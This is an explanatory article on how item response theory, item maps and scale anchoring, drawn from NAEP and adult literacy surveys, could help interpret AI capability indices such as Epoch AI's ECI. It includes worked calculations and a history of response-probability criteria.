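# Scale anchoring and item maps for interpreting AI capability scores

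## Why a capability score does not explain itself

A capability index summarises an AI model's performance across many tests in a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, computes its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. If a new model also scores 150, a reader can conclude that it is about as capable as GPT-5, but not whether it can repair a fault in a large program or how often it would fail. Epoch AI states in its *FAQ* that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves", although comparisons between models are meaningful.

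Researchers in educational testing faced the same problem in the 1980s and addressed it with two methods. An item map places descriptions of test questions along the score scale, at the points where examinees become likely to answer them correctly. In scale anchoring, analysts choose a few scores, find the questions typical of each, and ask subject experts to summarise what examinees at those scores can do. Both methods might also work for AI indices because the ECI and modern school surveys use the same statistical framework, item response theory.

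### How item response theory produces a score

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that put examinees' ability and items' difficulty on one scale and derive the chance of success from the distance between them. An item is any unit of a test that receives a score, such as a question. Wright, in *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model*, compares the procedure to finding a person's height with a set of sticks of known length. The person is taller than some sticks and shorter than others, so their height lies between the nearest two. Items serve as the sticks, except that an examinee succeeds on each one only with a certain probability.

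The two-parameter logistic model gives that probability as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the examinee's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its slope, or discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so difficulty is the point on the scale at which an examinee has an even chance of answering correctly. The slope determines how fast that chance rises as ability passes this point. Because examinees can guess on multiple-choice tests, Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, sets out a three-parameter version with a floor for guessing. With a floor of 25%, an examinee whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time.

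In the ECI, a whole benchmark serves as one item, and P is a model's expected score on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with a score of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. For ARC-AGI, the product a(θ − b) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, exp(−0.97) is 0.38, and P is 1/1.38, or 72%. For WeirdML, the product is 0.37 and P is 59%.

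At an ECI of 140 the order reverses, and Epoch AI expects 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. Weaker models score lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML and stronger models score higher, although Epoch's statistical model gives both benchmarks the same difficulty. A model must gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the combination that best reproduces the observed scores. As a result, new data on other models can shift a model's ECI slightly even when its own results have not changed. The method also assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the approach behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that this is not literally true and assume it for simplicity. In their data, Claude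 models scored higher than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on a multimodal one, so two models with the same ECI can have different strengths.

### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

In the logistic formula, θ and b matter only through their difference, and the difference only through its product with a. Adding a constant k to every ability and every difficulty therefore changes nothing:

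a((θ + k) − (b + k)) = a(θ − b)

Nor does stretching the scale by a positive factor k, provided that all slopes shrink by the same factor:

(a/k)(kθ − kb) = a(θ − b)

The example above survives any such rewriting.

| Version of the scale | Model's ability | Difficulty of both benchmarks | Slopes (ARC-AGI; WeirdML) | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 150 | 145.4 | 0.21; 0.08 | 72%; 59% |
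| 1,000 added | 1,150 | 1,145.4 | 0.21; 0.08 | 72%; 59% |
| Stretched tenfold | 1,500 | 1,454 | 0.021; 0.008 | 72%; 59% |
| Zero at the shared difficulty, ARC-AGI slope set to 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 1; 0.38 | 72%; 59% |

Benchmark results do not determine a scale's zero point or unit, so somebody has to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-5 scores about 2.6, and they note that it is not clear what such a number means. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These numbers are more convenient but no more meaningful. Testing organisations make the same sort of choice, and their scale scores are partly opaque on purpose. Moses reports a standard recommendation to pick a range that readers cannot mistake for a count of right answers, such as the 200 to 800 of the SAT, the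 US college admissions test.

Because of this freedom, ratios of scores have no meaning. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 (2.65, at its high setting) scores roughly one and a half times as high as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81). Relabeling the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 changes that ratio to 1.15. Ratios of gaps between scores stay the same. On the original scale, GPT-4 (1.60) is 0.21 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 0.84 below GPT-5, so the lower gap is a quarter of the upper one. On the relabeled scale, GPT-4 scores 125, and the gaps of 5 and 20 have the same ratio.

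Even equal gaps rest on a convention, namely the logistic curve. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear: in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Within the model this holds in a precise sense, since ten points multiply the odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight wherever the model starts. But one could also relabel 130, 140 and 150 as 1, 2 and 4, doubling the number with every ten points, and adjust the formula to match. If T and B are the relabelled ability and difficulty, then

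P = 1 / (1 + (B/T)^c), with c = 10a / ln 2

Every prediction stays the same, but the second ten-point gain is now twice as large as the first. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that modelling assumptions determine the ECI's intervals. This is correct, and it affects any claim that AI gained as much capability in one year as in another, because that claim depends on the chosen curve as well as the data. It doesn't affect rankings or expected benchmark scores.

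A well-chosen unit can help the reader somewhat. Wright describes one, the "WIT", under which an examinee 10 units above an item's difficulty succeeds 75% of the time and an examinee 20 units above it succeeds 90% of the time. This easily remembered rule works only because the Rasch model, the version of IRT that Wright defends, gives all items the same slope. The ECI's slopes vary, so a model 10 points above the difficulty of ARC-AGI should score 89% on it, but a model 10 points above the difficulty of WeirdML should score only 69%.

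### Comparison with others, and what an examinee can do

The number has no meaning of its own, so its meaning has to come from outside the scale. Testing specialists recognise two sources. Norm-referenced meaning comes from comparison with other examinees. If a runner finishes third in a local race, we know that only two people were faster, but not how fast the runner was. Criterion-referenced meaning comes from what an examinee can do. FairTest's *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests* uses the usual example of a driving test, which everyone who knows the rules and drives reasonably well can pass, however well the others drive.

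Popham stresses in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) that the distinction applies to interpretations, not tests. He imagines pupils spending a school year on 250 hard words, then taking a spelling test on a representative sample of them. Under a criterion-referenced interpretation, a pupil who spells 90% of the sample correctly has mastered about 90% of the 250 words. The same result may put the pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how classmates did. Popham also warns against taking "criterion" to mean a pass mark. By the end of the 1970s, most specialists used the term to mean the body of knowledge or skill, which someone must describe clearly before a score can refer to it.

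"About as capable as GPT-5" is a norm-referenced reading of an ECI of 150, and it mainly helps people who have used GPT-5. A criterion-referenced reading is harder to obtain because the ECI has no counterpart to the list of 250 words. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These are sensible aims for an index, but they do not make the benchmarks a representative sample of any defined set of tasks, so nobody can say that a model at 150 has mastered some percentage of a domain. Epoch AI does offer a chart that converts any ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. This helps connect the ECI to specific tasks, but a reader who learns that a model should score 72% on ARC-AGI still needs to know what the puzzles are like.

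### Why NAEP gave up percentages

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the US government's recurring survey of what schoolchildren know and can do. It began in 1969 with 17-year-olds and soon added 9- and 13-year-olds. NAEP tests samples of students, gives each student only part of a large pool of items, and reports results only for groups. Its intellectual founder, Ralph Tyler, wanted to describe what students could do, and he rejected the standardised tests of the day because they were designed to tell students apart. NAEP therefore reported the percentage of students who answered each item correctly and tracked progress through changes in those percentages, according to *White Paper on 50 Years of NAEP Use* (Mullis, 2019).

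Such results needed little explanation, since anyone could read the question and see how many 13-year-olds got it right. But *From The NAEP Primer* (Beaton, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) identifies the reports as the main problem of the early assessments, because readers had to generalise from single items to a whole subject such as science by themselves. NAEP then tried the average percentage correct over the whole pool, but these averages were not comparable when the pool changed. If ten items average 60% correct, replacing two that 90% of students answer correctly with two that 40% answer correctly lowers the average to 50%, although no student has become worse.

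The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which won the NAEP contract in 1983, replaced the percentages with IRT scales, starting with the 1983–84 reading assessment. IRT let ETS compare students who had received different booklets, link new results to old ones, and put all three age groups on one reading scale. ETS gave that scale a mean of 250.5 and a standard deviation of 50, partly to distinguish it from other test scores then in use. Mullis considers the change fundamental to measuring trends across assessments.

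But a reading score of 250 meant as little to a newspaper reader as an ECI of 150 does now. NCES, the federal statistics centre responsible for NAEP, concedes in *Describing NAEP Scale Score Distributions* that the scales do not directly give the meaning of specific points on them. According to Beaton and colleagues, the staff considered presenting each score as the estimated number of right answers on an imaginary 500-item test, but developed scale anchoring instead. *Interpreting Scales Through Scale Anchoring* (Beaton and Allen, 1992) gives two purposes for NAEP: mainly to compare groups of students, within a year and across years, but also to tell the public what these groups know and can do. The new scales served the first purpose well but not the second.

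AI measurement has followed a similar path, but faster. Someone who knows the problems in a benchmark can interpret a percentage score on it fairly easily. But many benchmarks saturate within years or even months, which means the best models score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them. Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks for that reason, but the resulting scores are no longer tied to particular problems.

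### What can serve as an anchor

A score becomes meaningful when it is tied to something people understand independently of the scale. Item maps and scale anchoring both use items for this purpose. Scores can also refer to levels of task demand, which experts set by using a rubric to rate how much knowledge or reasoning each task requires. Comparing a score with those of familiar AI models or groups of people, such as professionals in a field, gives it norm-referenced meaning. A score can also be expressed as the length of task that a model completes, measured in the time a skilled human needs. This is a mixed case, because it describes tasks through the people who perform them. For their own scale, Ho and colleagues proposed counting progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" and, because intuitions about models are vague, also mapped capability to human task times.

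"Anchor item" has two meanings in testing. In scale anchoring, an anchor point is a score chosen for description, and an anchor item typifies that score, meaning that students at that score usually succeed on the item and students at the next lower anchor point usually do not. In test linking, which puts two tests on one scale, an anchor item is an item that appears in both tests, and it need not typify any score. *Equating/Linking with Anchors* describes how analysts hold the difficulties of these shared items at their earlier values while estimating everything else, and release any item whose difficulty has changed. Below, "anchor item" has only the scale-anchoring sense, and items shared by two tests are called "common items". Epoch AI also calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 its "anchor models", which are called "reference models" below.

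## How an item map places a task on a scale

To build an item map, analysts first estimate the curve that relates ability to the chance of success on an item. They then choose a response probability (RP) criterion, which is the chance of success at which they will count an examinee as able to do the item. RP65, for example, means 65%. They find the score at which the curve reaches that chance and place a short description of the skill there. Most of the disagreement about item maps concerns the choice of RP criterion, because it can move an item by more than half the width of a reporting level.

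### From a curve to a location

The National Adult Literacy Survey of 1992 tested how well American adults could use everyday printed material, and reported prose literacy on a scale from 0 to 500. One task was to write a brief letter explaining an error on a credit card bill. To find its place on the scale, start from the three-parameter model, in which c is the guessing rate:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

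Set P equal to the criterion p, subtract c from both sides and divide by 1 − c:

(p − c) / (1 − c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Inverting both sides and subtracting 1 leaves exp(−a(θ − b)) = (1 − p) / (p − c). Taking logarithms and solving for θ gives the item's location:

θ = b + (1/a) ln((p − c) / (1 − p))

The criterion has to be higher than the guessing rate, c, because the curve never falls below it. In a tutorial on building tests from released questions, Klugman implements the same formula in working code for NAEP items. NAEP's version of the model multiplies a by 1.7, and the code then converts θ to the reporting scale. For one part of the 2013 fourth-grade mathematics test, it multiplies θ by 31.90 and adds 240.98.

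Nobody could get the letter right by guessing, so the guessing parameter c is zero. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005), a review of the survey's reporting levels, puts the task's 50% point at about 246.5. A slope of 0.0414 per scale point fits the task's published curve. For a criterion of 65%, ln(0.65/0.35) is 0.62, and dividing by 0.0414 gives 15 points, so the task maps at about 262. For 80%, ln(0.80/0.20) is 1.39, which gives 33.5 points, so the task maps at 280. The survey's analysts calculated the same locations.

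Kolstad mapped the prose tasks at several criteria in *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, a chapter of the survey's technical report. Some of his results follow.

| Task | RP50 | RP65 | RP80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a country in a short article | 102 | 123 | 149 |
| Underline the sentence explaining an action in a short article | 169 | 194 | 224 |
| Locate one piece of information in a sports article | 171 | 188 | 210 |
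| Write a brief letter explaining a billing error | 246 | 262 | 280 |
| State in writing an argument from a long newspaper story | 278 | 300 | 329 |
| Compare two metaphors in a short poem | 332 | 351 | 375 |
| Interpret a brief phrase from a lengthy news article | 378 | 398 | 424 |

Within each column, higher scores go with longer texts and more interpretation, as the map's makers intended. Each row shows how much a task's position depends on the criterion. The criterion can also change the order of tasks. Underlining the sentence is slightly easier than the sports task at RP50 but 14 points harder at RP80, because its curve rises more slowly.

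An item that allows partial credit appears on the map more than once. For its writing assessment, NCES maps each level of the scoring guide at the score where students have a 65% chance of reaching that level or a higher one. These locations can be far apart. In Klugman's example from fourth-grade mathematics, students had to compose numbers using place value to find the winners of a game. A minimal answer maps at 219 and an extended one at 315.

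The description at each location names a skill and is broader than the item behind it. This lets a testing agency keep most questions secret, but writing the descriptions requires judgement. Kolstad (2018) points out in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping* that an item can be hard for accidental reasons, such as a tempting wrong option. Experts who write descriptions have to look past these, as far as they can, to the skill the item requires. The mapped items are only a sample of those that could have tested the same subject.

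### Correcting for guessing

Because of guessing, a 65% success rate means less on a multiple-choice item than on one where examinees write their own answer. Analysts can correct for this by applying the criterion only to the part of the curve above the guessing rate:

p = c + (1 − c) × 0.65

For multiple-choice items with four options, the criterion adjusted for guessing is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.7375, or 74%. For five options, it is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.72, or 72%. NAEP's *Item Mapping Procedures* sets the criterion at 74% for multiple-choice items and 65% for items that require a written answer.

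With the corrected criterion, (p − c)/(1 − p) reduces to 0.65/0.35, so the guessing rate drops out of the location formula. A four-option item and a written item with the same difficulty and slope then map to the same point, 0.62/a above b. If analysts used 65% for both, the four-option item would lie 0.13/a above b and would look easier than the written item only because students could guess.

The adult literacy survey used 80% for every item without such a correction. This made little difference to its prose map because only two of the 41 prose tasks were multiple-choice, but one of them later appeared in a newspaper story based on a misreading of the results.

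### How the criterion moved

For NAEP's 1983–84 reading scale, Albert Beaton of ETS chose a criterion of 80%, which Kolstad describes as admittedly arbitrary. Beaton followed a 1982 paper by Bock, Mislevy and Woodson, who called the 80% point an item's "mastery threshold".

When ETS tried this approach on the 1986 mathematics assessment, too few items mapped at the top anchor level, so the staff chose 65%, midway between 80% and 50%. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, had the same problem when it wanted exemplar items for its achievement levels. Few items mapped at the Advanced level under the 65% criterion, so the board lowered it to 50%. Both criteria were chosen because there were too few hard items, and a different pool of questions might have led to a different definition of what students "can do".

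Accounts of this history conflict. The National Research Council writes that NAEP still used 80% at the time of the 1992 literacy survey and later changed to 67%. Kolstad's dates are better supported. He cites NAEP's technical reports for 1983–84 and 1985–86, and he reproduces a 1994 memo in which Eugene Johnson, NAEP's technical director, describes how NAEP mapped its 1992 writing tasks at 65%. NAEP's documentation also gives 65%. State testing programs commonly use 67%, or two chances in three, which is easy to explain to panels of judges.

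In the memo, Johnson calls 65% arbitrary but defends it as a compromise. At 65%, the highest score category on most of the 1992 writing tasks already mapped well above nearly all students, and at 80% the two highest categories probably would have. At 50%, students at a given score would have only even odds of producing the work the map describes there. NAEP's Design and Analysis Committee reconsidered the question in 1994 and 1995, and NAEP then adopted the pair of 65% and 74%. According to NAEP's documentation, the choice rested partly on an intuitive judgement about which values would best represent students' skills.

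Adult surveys kept the 80% criterion for longer. ETS carried it over from NAEP to a 1985 survey of young adults, which included some NAEP reading questions, and then to the 1992 survey to keep the two surveys comparable. Kolstad finds this reason unconvincing because analysts apply the criterion only when they report results, so they could have remapped the 1985 tasks under any other criterion.

### Mastery and information

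One argument for a high criterion is that readers who are told people at a certain score can do a task expect those people to do it fairly consistently, but at RP50 half of them fail. Many readers also take 50% to mean pure chance, although someone who has to write a letter is very unlikely to succeed by luck. A higher criterion also reduces false positives, meaning people who score above an item's location and still get it wrong.

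A statistical argument seems to support a value near two-thirds. In IRT, an item's information measures how precisely responses to it locate an examinee on the scale. For an item without guessing, it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

*On Score Locations of Binary and Partial Credit Items and Their Applications* (Huynh, 1998) proposes placing each response where its share of the item's information, I, is greatest. A correct answer's share is P × I, or a²P²(1 − P). Its derivative with respect to P is a²(2P − 3P²), which is zero at the peak, where P is 2/3. With a guessing rate of c, the peak is at (2 + c)/3, which is also what the guessing correction gives when applied to two-thirds. For an item with four options, that is 75%. NAEP's 65% and 74% are very close to Huynh's 67% and 75%.

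Huynh's result depends on counting only the information from correct answers. The information from incorrect answers peaks where one-third of examinees succeed, and total information peaks where one-half do. NAEP's documentation states that using total information would imply a criterion closer to 50%. Huynh's calculation is useful for setting the criterion once someone has decided that a map should describe successes, but it doesn't justify that decision.

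Robert Mislevy, one of the three people who had proposed the mastery threshold, described a related paradox to NCES in 1999. An item provides the most information about examinees whose ability equals its difficulty, even though their success on it is the hardest to predict. This is because the formula for information, P(1 − P), is also the variance of the outcome, a standard measure of how unpredictable it is. The value falls from 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% to 0.16 at 80% and 0.05 at 95%, since a correct answer adds almost nothing to what we knew when success was nearly certain.

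An item measures ability most precisely at the point on the scale where people have about a 50% chance of success, which is also where it is hardest to predict whether they will succeed. That point suits a psychometrician building a scale, but not a reader who wants to know whether people at 250 can write the letter. Researchers face the same choice with AI time horizons, which they report at both 50% and 80% success.

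### Kolstad's case for 50%

Kolstad, who worked on both NAEP and the adult literacy surveys at NCES, argues that maps should use a 50% chance of success. His first objection is that the mastery argument requires a criterion well above 50% but doesn't determine which one. Values of 70%, 75% and 85% would all satisfy it, and each would produce a different map. The 50% point follows from the model, because it is where a person's ability matches the item's difficulty and success depends on everything else that affects performance.

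A high criterion also moves some items more than others. The location formula adds 0.62/a to an item's difficulty at RP65, so the flatter the curve, the larger the addition. Kolstad illustrates this with two hypothetical items, B and D. At RP50 they map at 205 and 235, 30 points apart. At RP65, B moves up 21 points to 226 and D moves up 44 points to 279, so the gap grows to 53. D has the flatter curve, so success on it depends less on the ability the scale measures. Kolstad thinks such items should count for less in a description of the scale, but a high criterion moves them the most.

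D is correctly placed at 279, because examinees need that score for a 65% chance of success. But much of the distance between B and D at RP65 comes from D's unreliability rather than its difficulty, so experts reading the map could wrongly infer that D requires a much more advanced skill than B.

He also shows that raising an item's location by x points has the same effect on its predicted success as lowering everyone's score by x:

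θ − (b + x) = (θ − x) − b

On the literacy survey's document scale, which covers forms, tables and similar material, raising the required chance of success from 50% to 65% is equivalent to subtracting about 17 points from every adult's score, or 20 if the calculation includes the weakly discriminating items. Kolstad argues that no testing agency would announce such a deduction, but the public accepts the equivalent change to the items. The comparison is fair only if readers drop the percentage. "An 80% chance at 280" and "a 50% chance at 246" are both true of the letter task and describe the same curve, so they conflict only when each is shortened to "can do it".

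Kolstad defends the 50% criterion with an idea from Louis Guttman, who in 1950 described an ideal scale on which people pass every item up to some difficulty and fail every harder one. Real answers are less orderly. Someone may fail an item whose difficulty matches their score, but to keep that score they must have passed another item instead, which in Kolstad's example has to be a harder one. A person who fails the matching item has therefore succeeded elsewhere at about the same level. When Kolstad and his colleagues rearranged the answers from three surveys into Guttman's pattern, the hardest item passed had an average success probability near 50%.

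This is a good defence of the claim that the person has reached that level of the scale, but it is less useful to a reader who needs to know about one particular task. An employer who needs someone to write letters gains nothing from learning that an applicant who can't write them can compare metaphors.

### The misreading of the 1992 literacy survey

The literacy survey shows why readers need to know the criterion. Its analysts divided the prose scale into five levels, using the tasks' 80% locations to set the boundaries at 225, 275, 325 and 375. The first report printed an item map but did not mention the 80% criterion. It placed nearly half of American adults in the two lowest levels, although most people in those levels had said they read and wrote English "well" or "very well".

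The *New York Times* covered the findings in September 1993. It printed three Level 2 tasks, one from each of the survey's scales, and reported that about half of those tested could not answer anything harder. The prose task asked about instructions for repairing an appliance. According to Kolstad, this task mapped to 275 on the scale, and 52% of adults scored at least that high, but 72% answered it correctly. The reporter had assumed that people with less than an 80% chance of answering a task correctly could not do it at all.

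Guessing probably also explains part of this gap. The National Research Council lists what appears to be the same task, from a 1990 survey of job-seekers, as a multiple-choice item with a guessing rate of 27%. If 72% of adults succeeded with the help of guessing, the model implies that about 62% would have succeeded without it, since 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.62 is 0.72. Guessing would then explain about half of the 20-point gap. Kolstad reports similar differences for the other two tasks in the story.

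In another of his examples, nearly half of adults answered a prose task correctly. At RP80 the task mapped at 317, and only a quarter of adults scored that high. Very few people above 317 got it wrong, so the map described them accurately. But roughly half of the people who answered correctly scored below 317, and a reader who took the map literally would treat their success as an accident. These people are false negatives, and raising the criterion always produces more of them.

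Kolstad tested how much the survey's main findings depended on the 80% criterion by recalculating the boundaries for other values. He adjusted the boundaries so that each level would still contain tasks with similar demands.

| Criterion | Top of Level 1 | Top of Level 2 | Adults in Level 1 | Adults in Level 2 | Adults in Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 225 | 275 | 20% | 27% | 3% |
| 65% | 202 | 250 | 13% | 19% | 12% |
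| 50% | 183 | 230 | 9% | 13% | 24% |

The share of adults in the bottom two levels falls from 47% to 22%, and the share in the top level rises eightfold, although nobody's score has changed. Moving from 80% to NAEP's 65% shifts the boundaries by 23 to 30 points, far more than the 0.7-point standard error of the national average. The survey had measured the population precisely, but most readers' impression of the results depended largely on a convention they had never heard of.

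Kolstad's table shows how much the labels depend on the threshold, but it does not prove that 80% was wrong. The National Research Council points out that the same published result can truthfully be reported as the share of adults who perform the tasks with 80% accuracy. The problem is using the same threshold for claims about what people can do and claims about what they cannot do. A high threshold supports the first kind, but Kolstad argues that the second needs a low one, such as 20%. At RP20, only 5% of adults fall in Level 1, close to the 4% who answered no prose tasks correctly. Another 15% score between 142 and 225, the 20% and 80% boundaries of Level 1, and for them neither success nor failure on such tasks is assured.

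A person can answer about 80% of the Level 3 tasks correctly and still score in Level 2, so the levels can also mislead readers who assume someone in Level 3 has that success rate. Kolstad calculated the score of a person who correctly answers all the tasks in Levels 1 and 2, the easiest nine of the eleven in Level 3, and none above Level 3. That score is 268, which is in Level 2. Answering all eleven would raise it to 277, just inside Level 3.

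The RP criterion can also affect pass marks. In the bookmark method, judges go through a booklet of items ordered by difficulty and mark the place where a borderline candidate would stop answering correctly. Analysts then use the criterion to convert that place into a score. In Kolstad's illustration, the same bookmark yields a pass mark of 252 at RP50 and 286 at RP65. Judges who know the criterion could compensate by moving the bookmark, but the National Research Council doubts that they fully do so, because phrases such as "likely to answer correctly" do not correspond to exact probabilities.

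### Four ways to place an item

Kolstad sets out four ways for experts describing a scale to place items on it. One is to add the same number of points to every item's difficulty, whatever the item's slope, and to choose that number based on how people will use the results. This makes the choice openly a matter of policy. A programme that offers remedial teaching might subtract points, so that it describes people as unable to do a task only when they very probably are. But no single adjustment suits all the purposes of a survey like NAEP.

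Another option is to match the item to the population. If 72% of people answer an item correctly, analysts place it at the score that 72% of people reach. This rule would move the appliance task from 275 to roughly 240, judging from Kolstad's tables, and would have made the newspaper's mistake impossible. It sets stricter standards for easy items and looser ones for hard items, which moves items closer together on the map. Each location also depends on the population, so an item could move when the population changed even if its difficulty stayed the same.

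A different rule is based on Guttman's pattern. Analysts imagine someone who passes an item and every easier one but fails all the harder ones, calculate that person's score, and place the item there. The resulting map agrees well with the number of correct answers needed to reach each score, and Kolstad thinks that people without statistical training can follow the reasoning. This rule places easy items lower and hard items higher, which spreads the map out.

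The simplest method is to place each item at its difficulty, b, without adjusting for guessing. The same standard then applies to items and examinees, and items with flat curves are not shifted further than others. Kolstad prefers this placement on technical grounds and suggests explaining it with Guttman's pattern. He concedes that the mastery idea will probably continue to influence expert panels until they find another explanation that is equally intuitive.

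The National Research Council faced the same problem and compromised on 67%, but noted that the value is arbitrary. Its statistical analysis slightly favours 50%. For the letter task, the uncertainty of the location grows from three points at RP50 to four at RP67 and five at RP80, because the curve flattens towards the top. Since these differences are small, the choice depends on what readers will understand and on the stakes. Licensing practitioners requires more assurance of mastery than running a survey that has no consequences for those who take it.

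The council also questioned whether an item needs a single location. The survey had described the letter task as one of the easier tasks in Level 3, but about 55% of people in Level 2 could do it. The council therefore recommended that any future item map show the chance of success at every level. For the letter task, the curve gives about 13% at a score of 200, 54% at 250 and 90% at 300. Readers can then apply the standard that suits their purpose.

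## How scale anchoring describes a score, and how well the descriptions hold

An item map shows where individual tasks lie on a scale, but readers have to work out what the tasks near a given score have in common. In scale anchoring, a panel of experts works this out for a few chosen scores, called anchor points, and writes a paragraph about each. These paragraphs are easier to use than a map of 40 tasks, but in writing them the experts generalize beyond what the tasks alone can show.

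### Selecting the items

Beaton and Allen divide the procedure into a statistical component, in which analysts find items that discriminate between successive points on the scale, and a consensus component, in which subject experts interpret those items. ETS placed NAEP's early anchor points at round numbers such as 200, 250, 300 and 350. Loomis (2018), in *Anchor Studies for Analysis of NAEP Achievement Levels*, gives the rules for the 1992 mathematics assessment. An item anchored at a point if it met four conditions:

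- At least 65% of students at that point answered it correctly.
- At least half of the students at the next lower anchor point got it wrong.
- The success rate at the lower point was at least 30 percentage points lower.
- The item lay within 12.5 score points of the anchor point, on either side.

For multiple-choice items, analysts used criteria of 74% and 72%, which correct for guessing. The comparison with the lower point excludes items that describe both points equally well. Without it, an easy arithmetic item that nearly everyone gets right would help describe every score on the scale.

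Suppose the anchor point is 300 and the next lower one is 250. The three invented items below require written answers and follow the logistic curve. For item A, the success rate at 300 is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.045 × 20)), or 71%.

| Item | Difficulty | Slope | Location at RP65 | Success at 250 | Success at 300 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 0.045 | 294 | 21% | 71% | Anchors at 300 |
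| B | 265 | 0.020 | 296 | 43% | 67% | Fails: the gap is only 24 points |
| C | 248 | 0.040 | 263 | 52% | 89% | Fails: over half succeed at 250 |

Item C separates students almost as well as item A, but it lies between the anchor points. Item C is too easy to typify 300, and it cannot typify 250 because only 52% of students there answer it correctly. Many items fail to qualify for the same reason, since bands 25 points wide around anchor points 50 points apart cover no more than half of the scale. Kolstad reports that only about half of the items qualified as anchor items in ETS's early work on the reading scale.

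Moving the anchor points would not help item B, because its curve is too flat. A logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so an item gains 30 percentage points over the shortest distance when it rises from 35% to 65%. That rise requires the exponent to change by 2 × ln(0.65/0.35), or 1.24. If the anchor points are d points apart, the slope must be at least 1.24/d, which is 0.025 for points 50 apart and 0.062 for points 20 apart. The billing-letter task from the adult literacy survey, with a slope of 0.041, is steep enough for points 50 apart but not for points 20 apart. A test or AI benchmark whose items have flat curves can support only a few widely spaced descriptions.

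### From items to a paragraph

Two international surveys document the experts' role in detail. TIMSS tests mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades, and PIRLS tests reading in the fourth. *Using Scale Anchoring to Interpret TIMSS Achievement Results* (Khorramdel, Aldrich and Bookbinder, 2024) explains that staff for TIMSS 2023 first prepared a file on every item. Each file contained a draft description of the skill, the answer key or scoring guide, the item's place in the content framework and the expected success rate at each anchor point. Staff sorted the files by anchor point, then by topic, then by how fully each item met the selection rules.

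A committee of subject experts met in June 2024, went through the items one at a time, and agreed on what a correct answer to each one showed. The experts then summarised the items at each anchor point and chose some to publish as examples.

*Using Scale Anchoring to Interpret the PIRLS 2021 Achievement Results* (Wry, Fishbein and von Davier, 2023) reproduces one of these files, for a multiple-choice question about a story called "Shiny Straw". The agreed description is "Retrieve and recognize a character's plan of action". The expected success rates are 48% at a score of 400, 69% at 475, 86% at 550 and 94% at 625. The item anchors at 475. The PIRLS experts left out some partial-credit items because they could not find a meaningful description for them.

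These short descriptions can fail to show why one item is harder than another. One PIRLS item that anchors at 400 has the description "Evaluate the whole story and recognize a central idea". An item on a different story anchors at 475, and its description is the same except that it has "the central idea" instead of "a central idea". PIRLS classes both stories as easy, and a reader could not tell from the descriptions what made the second item harder.

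Where a reading item anchors often depends on how difficult its text is. In PIRLS 2021, 36 of the 54 items on easy literary texts anchored at 400 or 475, compared with 10 of the 60 on difficult ones. Wry and colleagues report that the experts therefore also wrote separate descriptions for each level of text difficulty. A NAEP reading panel had found the same problem in 2009. Its descriptions named the same skills at fourth, eighth and twelfth grade, although the texts were far harder in the later grades. The panel wrote a preamble explaining that the skills could not be separated from the text, and asked NAEP to always print it with the descriptions.

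### Where to put the anchor points

Anchor points can also be set at percentiles instead of round-number scores. For its 1994 reading, geography and US history assessments, NAEP anchored items at the 25th, 50th and 90th percentiles, using a range of five percentile points on either side, so each description applies to a known share of students. But the score at a given percentile changes when the population improves or declines, so a description written for the median student of 1994 may not fit the median student of a later year.

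Anchor points can also be set at the cut scores that separate reporting levels. NAEP did this for reading in 1992, but without requiring a lower success rate at the level below. The band also extended 12.5 points below each cut score. Loomis notes that, as a result, the description of a level sometimes drew on a substantial share of items from the level below.

TIMSS and PIRLS use four fixed scores, called international benchmarks: Low (400), Intermediate (475), High (550) and Advanced (625). TIMSS has kept the same four scores since 2003, although its experts revise the descriptions in each round. A multiple-choice item anchors at a benchmark if at least 65% of students at that benchmark answer it correctly and fewer than 50% of students at the benchmark below do. An item that requires a written answer anchors at a benchmark if at least 50% of students there succeed, with no condition on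 the benchmark below. Neither survey requires a 30-point gap.

These rules are more lenient than NAEP's in 1992. The "Shiny Straw" item anchors at Intermediate, but its 21-point gap and 69% success rate would each have disqualified it in NAEP. The rule for written answers can produce odd results near the threshold. Wry and colleagues illustrate the rule with an item that 18% of students at Low, 50% at Intermediate, 82% at High and 96% at Advanced should answer correctly. It anchors at High, presumably because the unrounded figure for Intermediate was just under 50%. The item helps to describe students at 550, although half of those at 475 can also answer it.

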